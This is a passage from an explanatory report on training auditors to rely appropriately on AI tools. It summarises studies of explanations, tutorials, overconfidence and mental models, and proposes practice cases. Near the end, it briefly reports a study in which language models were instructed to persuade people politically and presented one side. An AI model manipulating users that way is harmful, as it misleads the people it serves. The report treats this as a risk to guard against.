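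The result is therefore a poor reason to hide trainees' mistakes from them. He, Kuiper and Gadiraju recommend tutorials that show the strengths and weaknesses of both the person and the AI. An audit course could do this with a score sheet that counts four kinds of case: both right, only the auditor right, only the tool right, and both wrong. If only the auditor was right on three cases and only the tool was right on six, the auditor can look for what the six have in common. A list of the auditor's mistakes would not show which of those cases the tool got right.

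### Learning the patterns a model has found

Practice can also teach people to do the task better themselves. In *Why is 'Chicago' deceptive?*, Lai, Liu and Tan (2020) used hotel reviews in three experiments, each with 480 US online workers. They built tutorials from patterns a simple machine learning model had found in the reviews. For example, the word "Chicago" was more common in fake reviews, because people who imagine a stay tend to name the city instead of specific places.

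Some participants judged ten example reviews. After each one, they saw the right answer, the model's verdict and the words that had influenced it. Others read guidelines taken from scientific papers, and some did both. Participants then judged 20 new reviews without help. Those who had trained were right about 60% of the time, only slightly more often than untrained participants. The model was right 86% of the time. Only the guidelines and randomly selected examples led to a statistically significant improvement. Examples that an algorithm had chosen to cover the model's main patterns worked no better than random ones.

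In the third experiment, everyone saw explanations in the form of highlighted words while judging the new reviews, but only half had taken a tutorial first. The trained half was more accurate, so practice added to whatever help the explanations gave.

Before the experiments, Lai and colleagues watched 16 engineering students try the tutorials. All 12 who saw examples were confused about why the model had highlighted certain words, and seven mostly memorised the words or matched patterns. This could mislead them on new cases. For example, a student who had memorised "Chicago" as a sign of a fake review could misjudge a real guest's specific comparison of a New York hotel with one in Chicago. An auditor who learns that midnight entries are suspicious, without learning why, could make the same kind of mistake.

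The model had classified all ten tutorial examples correctly, so trainees could not learn from them when it fails. The researchers also measured people's accuracy, not whether they relied on the model appropriately. Trainees' opinions were a poor guide to what worked. Of those who received both guidelines and selected examples, 90% found them useful, significantly more than among those who received random examples, but they were no more accurate.

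### Practising reasoning instead of learning about AI

A course could also teach auditors to question any conclusion, whether it comes from a tool, a colleague or the client. *Training novices to think, or giving them LLMs?* (Asirvatham, Betti and colleagues, 2026) tested training of this kind with 1,053 first-year students at a European university in November 2025. The researchers randomly assigned whole classes to receive training in causal reasoning, access to ChatGPT (running GPT-4o), both, or neither. Several of the researchers worked for OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT.

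The training consisted of worked examples and 12 two-option questions. Students practised setting out a chain of causes and effects, explaining why each link should hold, and saying what would show the claim to be wrong. They received an explanation after every answer, right or wrong. Students without the training answered the same questions with no instruction or feedback. Everyone then wrote about 180 words of advice on how the university could sell more merchandise to its former students.

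Students who received the training explained causes more often, by about 0.55 standard deviations, and were more likely to say when their claims would not hold, by about 0.85. They still did both when they had ChatGPT. Master's students rated the quality of the advice on a five-point scale, and ChatGPT raised these scores by 0.86 points from an average of 2.09. The training had no effect on the scores, or a slightly negative one, partly because the raters gave lower marks to advice that explained causes or stated its limits.

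This trial shows that a short course with feedback on every answer can teach a way of thinking that people continue to use when AI is available. However, the researchers reminded trained students to use their new skills just before the task, and an audit firm can't count on its auditors getting such a reminder. The trial also does not show whether the training improved reliance, because the researchers did not record which of ChatGPT's suggestions were right or whether students rejected the wrong ones. He, Bharos and Gadiraju's debugging exercise also gave feedback on every case, but it was meant to teach people to judge one AI system on a task they found difficult.

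Asking what would show a claim to be wrong is also close to professional scepticism. Auditors can ask this about both the tool's estimate and management's, and the habit stays useful when the supplier changes the tool. But a firm that teaches the habit also has to reward it, because auditors will soon learn to leave out their doubts if managers prefer short memos with standard conclusions.

### A practice set from past audits

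The set below is for a tool that estimates the cost of insurance claims. In normal use, the tool is wrong on 10% of claims, mostly injury claims under a new law. The firm takes 20 claims from past audits and runs the current version of the tool on the information that was available at the time.

| Type of claim | Tool right | Tool wrong | What the auditor practises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary motor claims | 6 | 0 | Accepting a sound estimate without needless work |
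| Motor claims where management argues for a lower figure | 2 | 0 | Keeping to a sound estimate under pressure |
| Injury claims under the old law | 4 | 0 | Not rejecting every injury estimate |
| Injury claims under the new law | 1 | 5 | Checking which compensation levels the tool used |
| Claims with a payment missing from the data | 0 | 2 | Comparing the tool's inputs with the file |

The tool is wrong on seven of the 20 claims (35%), and the trainer should explain at the start that its real error rate is 10%. The first four cases are three ordinary motor claims and one with a missing payment, so auditors see early that the tool is useful but can fail. The next eight are four pairs of similar injury claims. In each pair, the tool got the claim under the old law right and the one under the new law wrong. The last eight come a week later, in random order and without labels, so that auditors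 have to recognise the type of claim themselves. At ten minutes a case, the first session takes two hours and the second takes 80 minutes.

The trainer should not call an estimate wrong just because the final cost was different, since that would teach auditors to distrust sound estimates. If a claimant later developed a rare complication, a low estimate may have been reasonable when the tool made it. Two claims specialists could review each file as it stood at the time, without knowing the outcome, and the firm could keep only the cases on which they agree.

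### Why known outcomes are hard to obtain

Some outcomes take years to appear. Serious injury claims can be slow to settle, so a set of closed claims will contain too many simple ones. Claims under a new law are the most recent and the least likely to have closed, yet auditors most need practice on them. Lai and colleagues mention that courts, too, may wait a long time to learn whether a bail decision was a good one.

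Other outcomes never become known. If a tool missed a fraudulent journal entry and nobody else found it, the old audit file records the entry as correct. A trainer who relied on the file would teach auditors that the tool was right. Planted errors are therefore safer for training cases on journal entries.

Auditors may never get a final figure to compare with an estimate such as the value of goodwill. The company doesn't sell the business, and by the following year both the market and management's plans have changed. In these cases, trainers can tell auditors whether they found a flaw in the data or method, but not whether the estimate proved accurate.

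A case may be unusable for practice even when its outcome is known. Client confidentiality may require the firm to remove names, dates and places, but an accident date could show which law applies. The supplier may also have trained the tool on the same claims, which would make it look more accurate than it is. Mozannar, Lee and colleagues' method requires cases that the AI has not learned from, so a firm should ask which years the training data cover before it chooses its cases.

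## Checking what auditors believe about the tool after training

Auditors can finish a course confident that they understand the tool and still be wrong about how it works. A firm can check by asking questions that only someone who understands how it works could answer. These questions supplement a test of reliance. If a course fails that test, the answers help the firm tell whether auditors misunderstood the lesson or understood it but didn't act on it.

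### Four kinds of question

Mueller and colleagues describe a good mental model as one that helps people interpret and predict what a system does, simulate it in their heads and know its limits. The questions below test these abilities for the chain-ladder reserve model from the earlier example, which multiplies first-year payments by 1.5 and then by 1.2.

| Task | Question | Good answer | Poor answer |
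|---|---|---|---|
| Predict the output | The insurer hired extra claims staff and has paid $12 million by the end of the first year. It would normally have paid $10 million for the same accidents. What will the model project? | $21.6 million, which is $3.6 million too high, because the model treats faster payment as costlier accidents | $18 million, because the accidents are the same |
| Say what would reverse it | The model projects $18 million, above management's $17 million. What change in its inputs would put it below management's figure? | First-year payments of about $9.4 million or less | Evidence that the accidents were less serious than usual |
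| Name a failure | When could the model be badly wrong with no sign of it on the screen? | After a court ruling that raises compensation for serious injuries, because those claims settle late and first-year payments would look normal | When the data are poor or the year is unusual |
| Explain it to a colleague | What should a colleague who has to use the model tomorrow know about it? | It scales up first-year payments by the growth seen in earlier years. It knows nothing about the accidents, so check whether the insurer is paying at its usual speed | It uses machine learning to find patterns in historical data |

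The poor answer to the first question is a sensible estimate of what the accidents will cost, but the question was about what the model would project. An auditor who confuses the two may see $21.6 million on the screen and conclude that the accidents were worse than usual. The poor answer to the second question has a similar fault. Less serious accidents would reduce the real cost, but this model does not use the claim files as input. The last two poor answers are true of almost any model, so they would not help anyone decide what to check.

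### Setting and marking the questions

*Metrics for Explainable AI* (2018) suggests prediction tasks as a quick way to examine someone's mental model of an AI system. It advises asking people how confident they are in each prediction and why they made it. In a test of this kind described in *Alterfactual Explanations* (2022), participants saw eight examples, four of which the AI had classified as forged and four as authentic. Without seeing the AI's verdicts, they predicted each one, rated their confidence on a seven-point scale and gave their reasons. Confidence ratings are useful in training because they show whether an auditor who predicted wrongly was guessing or was sure of the answer.

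Eight cases are too few to judge one person, because someone who guesses on eight two-option questions has about a one in seven chance of getting at least six right. If the tool is right on 90% of the test cases, an auditor who knows the subject but nothing about the tool can score 90% by predicting that the tool will answer correctly every time. About half the cases should therefore be ones that the tool gets wrong.

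Because a language model's answers vary from run to run, the firm should ask auditors how often they expect a given result. For example, it could ask in how many of ten runs the contract tool would find a refund term hidden in an appendix, then compare their estimates with ten real runs.

Written explanations take longer to mark. *A Multidisciplinary Survey and Framework for Design and Evaluation of Explainable AI* (2018) lists interviews, thinking aloud and people's own explanations as sources of evidence, and mentions a study that also measured the length of those explanations. A firm should not reward length, since an auditor who writes fluently can fill a page without naming any of the tool's inputs. Instead, two markers who don't know which auditors took the course could check each answer against a short list of facts that a good answer must contain. *Metrics for Explainable AI* also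 describes a quicker task, in which people read an explanation and identify what is good and bad about it.

The firm should use more than one kind of question, because they can give different results. *Improving User Mental Models of XAI Systems with an Inclusive Design Approach* (2024) compared an AI system's explanations before and after a redesign, with 69 participants. The redesign improved participants' mental-model scores but not their ability to predict what the AI would do.

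Auditors should answer the questions after the reliance test. According to *Metrics for Explainable AI*, explaining something improves a person's understanding of it, so answering the questions first might itself improve auditors' results on the test.

### What people remember when the AI is gone

Using a tool can also change what auditors believe about the subject itself. *Expl(AI)ned* (Bauer, von Zahn and Hinz, 2023) studied this in two experiments that randomly varied whether people saw explanations. The explanations came with individual outputs, so the experiments did not test a training course.

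In the first experiment, 607 online participants decided whether to invest money with strangers, who could repay them or keep it. They saw ten traits of each borrower, such as competitiveness and patience. They made ten decisions alone, then 20 with an AI's prediction of whether the borrower would repay, and then judged the original ten borrowers again without the AI. About half also saw how much each trait had contributed to each prediction. The AI was right about 70% of the time, and participants didn't learn the outcomes of their decisions until the end.

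| Correct decisions | Alone, before | With the AI | Alone, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saw predictions only | 60.3% | 63.1% | 62.7% |
| Saw predictions and explanations | 60.7% | 57.5% | 56.5% |

The explanations presented competitiveness as evidence that a person would not repay, which is what many participants already believed. Seeing the explanations increased the weight participants gave to competitiveness by 240% while the AI was available and by 149% after it was removed. Seeing only the AI's predictions caused no clear lasting change.

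This made decisions worse because the most competitive borrowers repaid almost as often as the others (77% against 80%). When the AI predicted that one of the most competitive borrowers would repay, people who saw explanations overruled it 46.5% of the time, compared with 21.2% for people who saw only predictions. They had turned one part of the AI's calculation into their own rule and used it to overrule the AI's prediction.

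Beliefs that the explanations contradicted were harder to change. Participants initially gave the most weight to agreeableness, which the explanations showed to be almost irrelevant. They gave it less weight while the explanations were on screen but went back to weighting it heavily afterwards.

The second experiment involved 153 people from the German property industry, with an average of 13.8 years' experience. They estimated asking prices per square metre for flats in Frankfurt and Cologne, and said how much they thought three features, including the district's share of Green voters, raised or lowered the price. Those who saw explanations changed these beliefs by an average of €299, compared with €165 for those who saw only predictions. The explanations had more influence when they agreed with what people already believed, mainly where people had been confident.

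The participants then priced a flat without help in Chemnitz, a smaller eastern city with a very different market. For a district with few Green voters, those who had seen explanations priced the flat at €3,140 on average, while those who had seen only predictions priced it at €5,141. For a district with many Green voters, the averages were €6,092 with explanations and €4,600 with only predictions, though the evidence for this difference was weaker. Bauer and colleagues found no significant difference in accuracy between the two groups' Chemnitz prices. The result shows that even professionals can apply a pattern from one market to another where it does not hold.

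### If the model has learned a false pattern

Suppose auditors at a firm used to test weekend journal entries more heavily than others, so they found most of their errors there. A tool trained on those audits may treat weekend posting as a strong sign of misstatement, even if weekend entries are no more likely to be wrong than others. Weekend posting then appears in the tool's explanations all year, and auditors who already suspected weekend entries become more confident in that suspicion. They may carry it over to clients for whom the firm does not use the tool, and keep acting on it after the firm replaces the tool.

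The firm also loses a check on the tool, because auditors who share its error cannot correct it. The usual reliance measures may not show this loss. Suppose the tool is wrong on 20 test entries. At first, an auditor gets 15 of them right before seeing the tool's answers and keeps 12 of those right answers afterward. A year later, the auditor gets only five right and keeps four. Relative self-reliance, the share of right answers kept, is 80% both times, but the auditor now rejects only four of the tool's 20 errors, down from 12.

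To detect this, the firm should have auditors judge some cases without the tool, both before they start using it and several months later. The cases should include weekend entries with nothing wrong and weekday entries with errors. Trainers can also ask auditors what evidence, apart from the tool's explanations, supports a pattern they have come to believe.

People can also make the opposite mistake and ignore a sound explanation because it contradicts their beliefs. Bauer and colleagues suggest that managers could discuss such explanations openly and present the arguments for them, but the experiments did not test this.

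### Feeling competent and being competent

A trainee's confidence is poor evidence of what they can do. *AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser* (Fernandes, Villa and colleagues, 2024), a study led from Aalto University in Finland, had US online participants solve 20 logic problems from a law school admission test. Participants who used ChatGPT (GPT-4o) had to consult it at least once on each problem. Afterwards, everyone estimated how many they had answered correctly.

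| Group | Average score | Average estimate | Overestimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, first experiment (246 people) | 13.0 | 16.5 | 3.5 |
| ChatGPT, second experiment (245 people) | 13.3 | 17.1 | 3.8 |
| No AI, second experiment (207 people) | 9.7 | 13.6 | 3.9 |

In the second experiment, ChatGPT users scored higher than people without AI but overestimated their scores by almost four problems, even though they could earn extra money for an accurate estimate. People without AI overestimated by about the same amount, so the averages don't show that AI made self-assessment worse. But ChatGPT users' confidence was a weak guide to which answers were right. In the first experiment, it averaged 82 out of 100 for right answers and 77 for wrong ones.

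The first experiment also found that people who reported more technical understanding of AI overestimated their scores by more. Aalto University's *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance*, a news article on the study, quotes one of the researchers as saying that higher AI literacy "brings more overconfidence". The data do not establish that literacy causes overconfidence, because the finding is a small correlation (0.21, or about 4% of the variation). The other two parts of the literacy questionnaire, on critical appraisal and practical use, had no clear link with overestimation. People also rated their own literacy, so those who rate themselves generously would probably report both high literacy and high performance.

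Learning how an AI system works can also help people judge their own ability. von Zahn, Liebich and colleagues (2025) ran two experiments in which professionals made predictions in their own field and could hand each task to an AI. The researchers first gave some participants an explanation of the AI's overall logic, which is closer to a lesson than explanations of individual outputs are. These participants judged their own ability more accurately than the others, and they delegated more often and more effectively. The benefit came mainly when the explanation showed that the AI's logic differed from their own, which reduced their overconfidence.

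To use that finding, a firm could ask auditors to write down how they would estimate a reserve before teaching them how the model does it. It could also ask them after each test how many cases they think they handled correctly. In an interview study of audit firms, Seethamraju and Hecimovic examined an "illusion of competence" as one of the risks of relying on technology, but they did not measure it.

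### Agreeing with the answer and agreeing with the reasons

An auditor may agree with a tool's conclusion for reasons unrelated to how the tool reached it. For example, the tool may give a contract a high risk score because of a refund term, while the auditor accepts the score because the customer is short of cash. If the customer's finances improve, the auditor may wrongly expect the score to fall.

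*Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (Park, Varadarajan and colleagues, 2026) separated these two kinds of agreement. The 121 online participants, from the US and UK, completed a questionnaire about their values, then read three AI advisers' replies to eight everyday dilemmas. One dilemma was whether to accept a promotion or keep more time for one's children. For a participant who put family first, one adviser recommended keeping the time because children need their parents. Another recommended the same choice because it left the person free for a bigger job later. The third recommended the promotion because the money would support the family.

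Participants most often wanted to ask the adviser that shared their values but recommended the opposite decision (40% of the time), followed by the adviser that agreed with them on both (31%) and the one that agreed only on the decision (29%). This preference weakened when they chose advisers for new tasks, where none of the three was a clear favourite. Participants were also less willing to use any adviser when it would have more control. They declined all three in 12% of cases when they would only consult the adviser, and in 38% when it would act for them on the same tasks.

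Park and colleagues controlled what each adviser said and showed every participant all three, so the preference for shared reasons is an experimental result and not just a correlation. But they measured hypothetical choices between advisers on questions with no right answer, so the study cannot show whether shared reasons make people accept wrong advice. They also cite their earlier work, *Critical or Compliant?* (2025), for the finding that people examine an AI's reasoning less closely when they agree with its judgement. That could matter more in an audit, where a correct conclusion may rest on reasoning that will fail on the next contract.

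For each practice case, a firm should ask auditors whether they agree with the tool's conclusion and, separately, whether the tool's reasons support it. Some cases should combine a correct conclusion with a bad reason. Auditors who approve the reason in those cases have probably judged only the conclusion.

### A warning that reduced persuasion

People can become harder for an AI to persuade without reporting much less trust in AI. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) randomly assigned 3,208 Americans across two experiments to see a short warning or not. The warning said that language models can make honest mistakes but can also be instructed to persuade, and may present only one side of an issue. Participants then discussed politics with a model instructed to change their views, GPT-4.1 in one experiment and Grok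 4.5 in the other.

The warning reduced the change in people's views by 48%, with a plausible range of 37% to 60%. The average reduction was about two points on a 100-point scale. In the second experiment, also telling people which way the model would argue made no clear difference.

Trust in generative AI fell 0.8 points more (out of 100) with the warning than without it, a difference that could be due to chance. The plausible range for the warning's effect is from a fall of 2.4 points to a rise of 0.7, so the warning may have slightly reduced trust. A trust questionnaire would probably not have detected the warning's main effect.

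Orchinik and Rand did not test whether people became better at telling good arguments from bad ones. Most of the political questions had reasonable arguments on both sides, and every model was instructed to persuade. The warning may have made people resist good arguments as much as bad ones. An audit tool is not normally instructed to persuade anyone, although a model that repeats management's optimistic wording could still present only one side of an issue.

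### Knowledge, felt understanding, trust and reliance

These findings suggest that what people know about a tool, how well they feel they understand it, how much they trust it and what they do with its advice can change separately.

| Source | What changed or differed | What showed no clear change or difference | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Improving User Mental Models* | Mental-model scores | Predictions of the AI's behaviour | Comparison of separate groups |
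| Bauer and colleagues, first experiment | Weight on the AI's predictions fell by 27% with explanations | Expected accuracy of the AI (72% with explanations, 71% without) | Random assignment |
| Fernandes and colleagues | People who reported more technical knowledge overestimated their scores more | Actual scores | Correlation |
| Orchinik and Rand | Persuasion by the AI | Trust in generative AI | Random assignment |

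A result that is not statistically significant does not prove that nothing changed, and some of the studies' measures were rough. For example, Bauer and colleagues measured trust by paying people to guess the AI's accuracy, and accepted any guess within 20 percentage points. None of the studies measured all four things in the same people. They show that a firm cannot assume one measure can substitute for another, but they do not show that the four are usually unrelated.

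None of these four studies tested auditors. The closest evidence is Peecher and colleagues' finding that auditors who had written about their weakest skills gave less weight to AI-reliant advice. That experiment concerned how competent auditors felt and did not test what they knew about the tool.

A firm can learn most by comparing each group's answers with the group's decisions in the reliance test. If auditors predict the tool's errors correctly but still accept them, more teaching about the tool is unlikely to help, and the firm should look at deadlines, incentives and supervisors. If they reject the errors but cannot say why the tool made them, they are probably relying on their own expertise. That may be enough for familiar clients, but it will help them less in an industry they don't know.
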